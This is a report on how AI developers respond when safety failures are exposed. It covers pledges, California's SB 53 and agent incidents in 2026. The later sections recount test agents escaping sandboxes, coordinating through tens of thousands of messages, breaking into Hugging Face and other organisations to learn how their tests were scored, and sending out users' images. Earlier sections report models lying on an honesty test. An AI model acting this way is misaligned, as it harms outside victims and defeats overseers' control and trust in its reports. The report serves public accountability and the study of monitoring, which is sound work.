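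However, a false statement to investors in the prospectus would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something. The stated purpose, preventing theft, also fits Amodei's claim that no incident prompted the delay. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* notes that the same filing disclosed that four AI models had reached outside computer systems during tests, but the company responded to those incidents by suspending certain tests and pausing some other training. Outsiders still can't tell how much months of public alarm about such incidents influenced the decision to delay.

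Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic delayed alone, even if only for six weeks, which went further than that interpretation suggested.

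Because Anthropic had cancelled its general promise to pause, it could have started training in November without breaking any promise. It has now said publicly that it will wait until January, which is specific enough to be a commitment, but checking it requires someone inside the company. Anthropic has begun to admit independent evaluators, whom it promised the same kind of access as employees. They could confirm when training starts, but according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they have not received all of that access because the company wants to protect its trade secrets.

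## Reported breaches by AI developers, before and after California's law

Several cases from 2024 and 2025 show how companies react when somebody exposes a particular failure, which annual grades reveal little about. No American law yet required AI developers to follow their own safety policies, so what happened next depended mostly on who was watching and how burdensome a correction would be.

### A threat to staff that OpenAI dropped in six days

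In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

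OpenAI had made no public promise about its exit terms, so it had broken a norm rather than a commitment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such clauses and carried his signature. A day later, OpenAI began telling former employees that it released them from their promise not to criticise it, unless the promise had been mutual.

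The staff were the audience with leverage over OpenAI. Six months earlier, when the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within a week. A company that depends on a small pool of researchers can't comfortably defend a clause that threatens the savings of everyone it employs. Dropping the clause also gave up little, since by Altman's account OpenAI had never used it. Keeping it carried some legal risk, because American securities law already restricted contracts that stop staff from reporting to regulators. Whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements that July.

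The correction also made later exposures more likely. People who had left could now describe what they had seen without risking their equity.

### A pledge of computing power that nobody could check

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. A new team called Superalignment was to lead the work. Both of its leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He added that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a line repeated in Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. *Fortune* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to a fifth.

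The wording of the pledge made a breach hard to prove. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It would then have had to give the research 20 units by July 2027, or about 4 in the first ten months if it spread them evenly. If the team had received only 1 unit by May 2024, OpenAI might have broken its promise, or the team might have been due to receive most of its share later. Nobody outside the company knew how much computing power it had secured, either.

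Five US senators asked OpenAI in July 2024 whether it would honour the pledge. Altman answered publicly that the company was committed to giving at least a fifth of its computing resources to company-wide safety efforts, and presented this as what it had promised the year before. The new version was no longer limited to the computing power secured by July 2023, but "safety efforts" could include filtering an ordinary chatbot's answers. That is very different from the research OpenAI had promised to fund, so the statement was closer to a withdrawal of the pledge than a correction.

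The Hawaii resident behind the Today Headline article asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could demonstrate adequate safety measures. He listed the computing pledge among the commitments OpenAI had abandoned. OpenAI argued that the court should dismiss the case because regulating AI was a political question for Congress.

### Late safety reports from Google and xAI

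Google was among the companies that promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on their significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without one. When journalists pointed this out in early April, Google replied that the release was experimental and that it would publish a model card once the model was generally available. It published a short card on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April. The model didn't become generally available until June, so Google published both cards earlier than it had said it would, which suggests that the criticism had some effect.

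In late August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it had made at Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The letter can't have caused a publication that came four months earlier, and Google doesn't seem to have changed its practice afterwards. The lawmakers' leverage was their power to legislate. Although 60 lawmakers are a small minority of Parliament, the threat of legislation may still matter to companies. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, interpreted developers' cooperation with national testing bodies as part of an effort to avoid strict American and British rules.

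Elon Musk's company xAI had also promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. That month it published a draft that applied only to future models, and said it would finish the document within three months. The deadline passed in May without a new version, as The Midas Project pointed out. In July the company released Grok 4, then one of the most capable models available, without a system card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. xAI published a finished framework and a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August.

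Competitors' researchers had no obvious leverage over xAI. Its owner was unlikely to give way to embarrassment, and the US Defense Department seemed undeterred, announcing a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million within days of Grok 4's release. European law better explains the timing. Duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in the European Union on 2 August, and xAI had just agreed to sign the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice.

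Publishing the framework did not make xAI follow it. The new document contained an unusually clear rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 per cent of the time, just inside the limit. The rule may have begun to influence xAI's releases, or xAI may only have learned to pass the test.

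| What was exposed | What changed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former staff | 6 days after the first report |
| OpenAI's computing pledge | OpenAI restated it in broader terms | No known correction |
| No safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google published a short card, then a fuller one | 22 and 34 days after release |
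| xAI's missing framework | xAI published one | About 6 months after the Seoul deadline |
| No system card for Grok 4 | xAI published one | 6 weeks after release |

### Why some of these were corrected

The two OpenAI cases make the best comparison, because they involved the same company in the same month, and largely the same employees. OpenAI backed down on the exit agreements but not on the computing power. It lost little by giving up a threat it had not used, whereas giving up a fifth of its computing power would have left less for training and selling its main products. Former employees could also check whether OpenAI had released them, since they received the message themselves, but only a few insiders could check how much computing power a research team was getting.

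Employees may also have cared more about the exit clause, which threatened all of them personally, than about the pledge, which mattered most to a single team. That team's leaders had already used their strongest leverage by resigning. Their resignations drew attention to the broken pledge but did not restore the computing power.

Late safety reports fall in between. A company can publish one within weeks with little effort, and outsiders can see whether it has, so late reports tend to appear eventually. But Google had already benefited from releasing its model before the report, and it had no strong reason to publish the next model's report on time.

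### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first American law to deal directly with these promises. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

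A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must "implement" and "comply with" it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The framework must explain how the company sets its danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors, but the company chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself.

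Before or when it releases a new frontier model, the company must publish a report summarising the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. A system card can serve as this report. If the law had applied in March 2025, Google could not legally have released a new frontier model to the public and published its card three weeks later.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count only if someone is hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, if this happens outside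 a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A model that broke into another company's computers but injured nobody might not qualify.

In August 2026, after its own models had escaped from a test environment, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to require monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

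Much of what companies tell the state will never become public, because California's public records law exempts incident reports, reports by staff and summaries of risks from models used inside the company. Officials will therefore learn more than customers or campaigners. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report of combined, anonymised information about incidents, so the public may be unable to tell which company had an incident.

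### Protection for people who report

The law bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to their directors at least once a quarter.

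If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the employer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order the employer to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an employer that loses may have to pay the employee's legal costs.

The law's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, though California's general whistleblower law still protects others who report violations. The list of people to whom staff may report does not include journalists or the public. The law would make it much harder for a company to stop a safety researcher from speaking to the attorney general, but it mostly does not cover agreements not to criticise the company in the press, like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign.

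### How a company's own rule becomes enforceable

Under SB 53, a developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same limit applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a customer or campaign group that finds a breach can publish it but must rely on the state to seek a penalty.

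In August 2025, xAI could break its rule about lying and face only criticism. If the same wording had been in its statutory framework in 2026, releasing a model that scored 71.9 per cent, above the rule's limit of 50 per cent, could have been a violation, and a judge would have accepted or rejected xAI's claim that the rule did not cover coding models. Legislators would not have had to decide on the right limit, because xAI's rule already contained one.

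The fines are tiny compared with what is at stake. Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion, so a $1 million fine is to the company what 14 cents is to a person worth $100,000. In the earlier example, a company saved $100 million by skipping tests. Even if the state were certain to discover this and win, the court would have to find 100 violations at the maximum penalty to cancel the saving, and the law does not define how to count violations. The fines can therefore do little more than add to other losses, such as those from a public lawsuit.

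A company can also change its rules without anyone's permission, though it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Of the three options described earlier, the law makes breaking a promise somewhat less attractive but leaves withdrawing it almost as attractive as before.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the law came within weeks, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking it by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, a small nonprofit led by Tyler Johnston, campaigns for stricter AI safety and compares what AI companies do with what their policies promise.

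OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* described the model as the first release the company was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it had published voluntarily. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The framework called for safeguards against such a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

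OpenAI denied any violation. It argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and experts had found no such autonomy. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the report released with the model.

One weakness of this defence is that OpenAI wrote the rule and could have clarified it before it had a model to release. Another is that OpenAI acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. According to Gallagher, who writes for The Midas Project, two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, concluded that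 the wording was unambiguous. But both read it as critics, not as impartial judges, and OpenAI may sincerely have intended the meaning it later claimed.

SB 53 gives companies a defence for misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not for failing to follow their frameworks. In court, the main question would therefore probably be what the rule meant, which no court has decided. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

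The Midas Project raised a similar complaint about Google the same month. On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a well-known reasoning test, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then that Google had carried out additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this model all along.

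If the inference is right, the public used an undocumented new model for seven days. Whether that would break SB 53 depends partly on Google's own criteria. The law requires a new report only for a new or "substantially modified" model, and each large developer's framework describes how the company decides when a modification is substantial.

### Missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI describes it as both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the one it keeps under the European code. The document covers cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It defines three risk tiers for each of these except manipulation. In the lowest tier for loss of control, for instance, a model deceives people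 only in narrow situations where it is strongly prompted to. In the highest, nobody can reliably rule out that the model is evading human control.

That September The Midas Project made a second allegation, reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published no risk tier for any of them. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the highest rating for cyber risk, "critical". But that framework has no general assessment of loss of control, even though OpenAI itself was warning at the time about AI agents that escaped supervision.

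OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices met particular legal requirements.

The allegation is stronger than it first appears on one point but weaker on another, because OpenAI did not clearly promise to publish a tier for every model. It wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", reviews the tiers before accepting the remaining risk, and publishes "details" of its assessments when a model launches. It also called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. A lawyer could argue that a detailed system card without tiers fulfils all of this.

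The stronger argument rests on SB 53. OpenAI wrote in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it did so for GPT-6 Astra, the law required it to publish a summary of that assessment and its result when it released the model. If it did not, it had apparently not followed its framework. Publishing a good cyber assessment under another policy would not resolve this. OpenAI could reply that evidence elsewhere in its system cards amounts to an assessment of loss of control, even without that heading.

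By early December 2026, none of the three reports appears to have been corrected, and no penalty appears to have been imposed under SB 53. The attorney general sued OpenAI that November over its models' break-ins, but under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). He sought only $2,500 per violation in penalties, but also asked the court to order changes and make the company give up profits.

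### Did the law make companies quicker to respond, or vaguer?

There is little sign so far that SB 53 has made developers correct publicly reported failures faster. OpenAI repaired its exit agreements in six days before the law, and in 2026 it denied both of The Midas Project's allegations. The exit agreements put employees' savings at risk, while the 2026 allegations concerned disputed readings of technical policies, so the cases differ too much for a fair comparison. The law may also discourage quick repairs. Before 2026, a company could end an embarrassment by publishing a missing report. Now doing so might also provide evidence that it broke the law, so its lawyers have reason to prefer a firm denial.

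The law has made some breaches easier to expose. The Midas Project was able to base its complaints about OpenAI on a comparison of a published framework with a published system card, without needing leaked documents. This helps only when published documents can show whether a promise was kept.

The evidence that legal exposure makes promises vaguer is better, though not conclusive. The Preparedness Framework tied specific safeguards to specific levels of danger, so The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI in February of omitting one. In the newer Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards that bring risks down to "acceptable levels", but ties no specific safeguard to any level of danger. A similar accusation would be hard to make under that framework.

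Anthropic made a similar division earlier. It had publicly supported SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of using its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy to comply. Gallagher describes the legal document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The general promise to pause that Anthropic removed in February 2026 was in the voluntary policy, not the legal document. The legal document lists changes for four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the first three from its site, so outsiders can't check the list against the texts.

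The companies can reasonably answer that a legal document has to fit the definitions in two sets of laws, and that a voluntary policy is freer to experiment. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. If every sentence in a voluntary policy carried a penalty, companies might delete the most ambitious ones. Keeping two documents preserves those sentences for the public to read, at the price of leaving them unenforceable under the duty to follow the statutory framework. (They are not entirely outside the law, because a developer still may not make a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.)

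Promises were also vague before the law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Zhu's comparison of successive versions showed that developers were already weakening their commitments before 2026, so SB 53 can't be the only cause.

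The fines can't explain much of it either. Suppose a detailed framework contains 50 rules that an outsider could check, a vague one contains five, and the company has a 2 per cent chance of being penalised $1 million for each. The expected penalty is $1 million for the detailed framework and $100,000 for the vague one. The $900,000 difference is trivial for a company of this size. Companies that prefer vague legal documents are more likely trying to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, or to stay free to release models when they want.

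The ban on misleading statements could have a similar effect on what companies tell the public. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, since silence is safer than a statement that a court might find misleading. The defence for reasonable statements made in good faith should reduce this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept talking about such risks a great deal in 2026, which counts against the prediction, though they may be more guarded than they would have been without the ban.

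California can still influence how much detail companies must provide. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats this as one of the main decisions left open in carrying out the law. The decision also matters outside California, since New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers, the policy analyst Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. Ball has argued that leaving the content to companies is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best practice. Gallagher agrees that politicians shouldn't write technical standards but thinks companies shouldn't either. In American accounting, a private board of experts, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the rules that auditors check companies against. Nothing comparable exists for AI. In March 2026 the White House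 recommended that Congress override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks in their place. If Congress did so, enforcing developers' promises would again depend on publicity and on whatever older laws a prosecutor could apply.

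## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and what companies changed afterwards

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. These break-ins are the most serious safety failures that AI developers have publicly reported, so they are better evidence of whether reporting changes conduct than the disputes over California's law, which were about missing documents and unclear rules. OpenAI and Anthropic changed a great deal in the following months, but bad publicity was only one of several reasons for them to do so.

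### What happened and who knew

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran them as agents in a sandbox that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The agents got out, and over several days hundreds of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They obtained credentials and some private data there, and also got into a few accounts on other services and part of OpenAI's own research network.

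Anthropic's incidents were smaller and started earlier. An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environments for hacking exercises. Because of a misunderstanding, the test machines had internet access that neither company knew about. Anthropic had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but during the exercises three of them entered the real systems of three organisations. One reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and another put harmful software online that ran on 15 real systems.

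| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude models first enter an outside organisation's systems | Apparently nobody |
| Late May | OpenAI's agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 9 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face and other services | Hugging Face, which detects an intruder but can't identify it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, but not whose agents they were |
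| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | OpenAI, which tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents in its records | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies those affected | Irregular and the two organisations it could reach |
| 30 July | Anthropic announces the incidents | The public |

Hugging Face, the victim of the larger attack, went public first. It said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had informed law enforcement, but it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. It acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that a team had noticed some of the agents' behaviour in late May. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not realise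 the significance of what that team had seen. They repaired the affected system and the tests resumed.

OpenAI's admission on 21 July was quick, but silence would have been risky. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and had brought in forensic specialists. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* reports that Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI before OpenAI discovered what its agents had done, so p, in the earlier notation, was already high. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candour, because the two organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins and might never have noticed them.

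### Why one company's disclosure can make another look

Anthropic said in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI's announcement prompted its search. It started on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day when it found suspicious records. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed for about three months.

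This is the clearest effect of publicity in the episode. The April break-in had changed nothing at Anthropic because nobody there knew about it, but a rival's disclosure led the company to act within days. The disclosure seems to have worked by informing Anthropic rather than shaming it, since nobody had accused the company of anything. Anthropic had learned that a supposedly sealed test could reach real systems, which gave it a reason to check its own tests.

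Reviewing a small sample of test records is likely to miss such incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to a break-in, about one in 23,500. If staff had read a random 1 per cent of the records, they would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, and only after the tests had ended.

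Companies also have self-interested reasons to look for such incidents. After 21 July, any organisation with an unexplained intrusion could suspect an AI developer, so the chance of exposure rose for all developers. Outsiders can't infer much from a company's silence if it may not know whether it had any incidents, but Anthropic had shown that a developer could find them within two days, which made silence harder to excuse.

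A company that discloses second can also present itself favourably. Anthropic pointed out that its models had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had broken out through an unknown flaw, and that its newest model had stopped once it concluded that its target was real. (It also cautioned that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish that newer models behave better.)

Anthropic urged other developers to search their records. In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had also hacked an outside system because of a testing company's error, according to an article posted by the Office of Congressman Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The timing alone can't show that Meta searched its records because its rivals had.

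### What independent investigators could check

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the Hugging Face attack. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

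Wijk and colleagues also corrected the public account of why the agents broke in. OpenAI had first said the models were trying to get the test's answers from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, because many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass by deceiving the scoring system. This matters to developers trying to prevent a repeat, since guarding the answers better would not remove the agents' main reason for breaking in.

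The terms of the investigation limited what it could establish. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This left out the warning signs in May, the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself, and the company's planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published findings, although the investigators stated that they had noted any removal important to their conclusions.

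A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted either OpenAI to give investigators the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air crashes, or legislators to require such access after serious incidents. METR itself favours fuller investigations, which would assess whether a developer's planned repairs address the causes of the misbehaviour and could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Without a fuller investigation, the public has mainly OpenAI's word that it made the changes it announced and that they work.

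### OpenAI's pauses and new controls

OpenAI first acted before it had admitted anything publicly. On 19 July, after a security alert, it began stopping the test runs. The obvious explanation is that it wanted to limit the damage, since the agents had already gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that gave tools to its more capable models. It said this monitoring took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored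 models.

OpenAI said it took these steps because of the Hugging Face attack and signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking ability. But it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development once a model reached that level, until it had better safeguards. The August pause may therefore be a rare case of a developer keeping an expensive safety promise.

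Publicity could still have helped the company keep its promise. Breaking it a few weeks after the most notorious AI incident to date would have attracted far more criticism than usual. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI was then seeking federal approval to release its most powerful model, so the government also had leverage.

The new monitoring is more simply explained as an obvious fix that OpenAI had reason to make even without public scrutiny. The company already monitored much of its training and its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests from which the agents escaped. It found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

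The August measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's most advanced models exploited an error in a system's settings to reach the internet during training. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. The incident is a more likely cause of the pause than any news story, because OpenAI found and disclosed the failure itself. However, the attention since July probably made it harder for the company to continue as before.

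OpenAI also decided to train these models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages instead. Outsiders had already been telling the company to disconnect its models. In September, an OpenAI security engineer complained that nearly every one of his posts drew five to ten such comments, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). He thought the commenters misunderstood how training works. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that the safety benefit of training offline would justify the burden for a company that did it alone.

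Two later developments explain the decision better than the comments do. OpenAI had its own agents attack its training systems, and they found flaws in almost every service that still had some outside connection (Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*). Anthropic had also begun restricting its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. This weakened Adler's objection, because OpenAI would no longer be acting alone.

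In November, OpenAI described further controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company also writes safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough. It has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its research systems.

OpenAI published this description two days after California sued it. The controls would have taken longer than two days to build, but the state had been investigating since September, and a company that has already made changes can better argue that a court doesn't need to order them. Expected legal action is therefore a more plausible motive for the November measures than for the earlier ones. It can't fully explain the constant test attacks by OpenAI's own models, because the company had announced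 in August that it was investing in automated tests of this kind.

### Anthropic's monitoring and its rules for testers

Anthropic changed how it runs its own tests and what it expects of outside testers. As it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then introduced a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a staff member.

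It also asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to normally running such tests without internet access, checking this before each test, stating clearly which targets are in scope, and watching the model while it works. If the organisations keep these commitments, a repeat of the July findings should be much less likely. But Anthropic's partners make most of these commitments privately, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they have kept them.

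Much of Anthropic's other security work began before the break-ins became public, so publicity can't have caused it. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month so it could repair them, and began a company-wide security effort that redirected about 150 product engineers. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

This earlier effort makes the cause of the later changes easier to identify. Anthropic acknowledged that it had overlooked tests, particularly those run by outside partners. It changed how it ran them only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its records. The best explanation for the new rules is therefore that Anthropic learned of a serious failure through publicity. However, on 4 August, before Anthropic announced the rules, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during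 one of the institute's tests. That incident may also have influenced the rules for outside testers.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

It would be best to compare incidents that became public with similar ones that did not. OpenAI has told California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it has disclosed publicly. If its internal records show that it made changes just as quickly after the undisclosed cases, the incidents themselves probably prompted its response. If it mostly did nothing about those cases until reporters or officials asked, publicity or fear of the law probably mattered more.

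Dated records would also help. If staff decided to cut off internet access before a subpoena arrived, they could not have been responding to it, though they may have expected one. Lawsuits may eventually make such records public.

Customer pressure is the least likely cause of the changes so far. OpenAI reported that the July break-ins did not affect its customers' data or services, and its work on customer products continued during the August pause. But on 25 September it disclosed that its agents had sent data to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. Cancelled contracts, or safety conditions in new ones, would be evidence that customers put pressure on the company after that disclosure.

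### From disclosures to official demands

The day after OpenAI's announcement, *UK government probes OpenAI breach after 'unprecedented' hack* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the British government was looking into the breach. In early August, the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, was following developments but had not announced a formal investigation, according to LBC's *UK data watchdog monitors rogue AI agents after multiple hacking incidents*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government could regulate advanced models if voluntary testing no longer protected the public well enough.

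By October, ten AI developers had changed their data practices after dealing with the Information Commissioner's Office, which was turning its attention to AI agents (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The changes concerned how personal data was handled, so they are not evidence that Britain made anyone test models more safely.

The European Commission's AI Office sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It had judged the documents they disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In this case, publicity prompted officials to ask for more than the companies had volunteered. Lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents.

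The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is a less clear example. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and sent legal demands to those two about two weeks later. But the FTC's chairman had begun the inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, so the disclosures can't have started it, though they gave the agency more to ask about. The FTC is now seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports.

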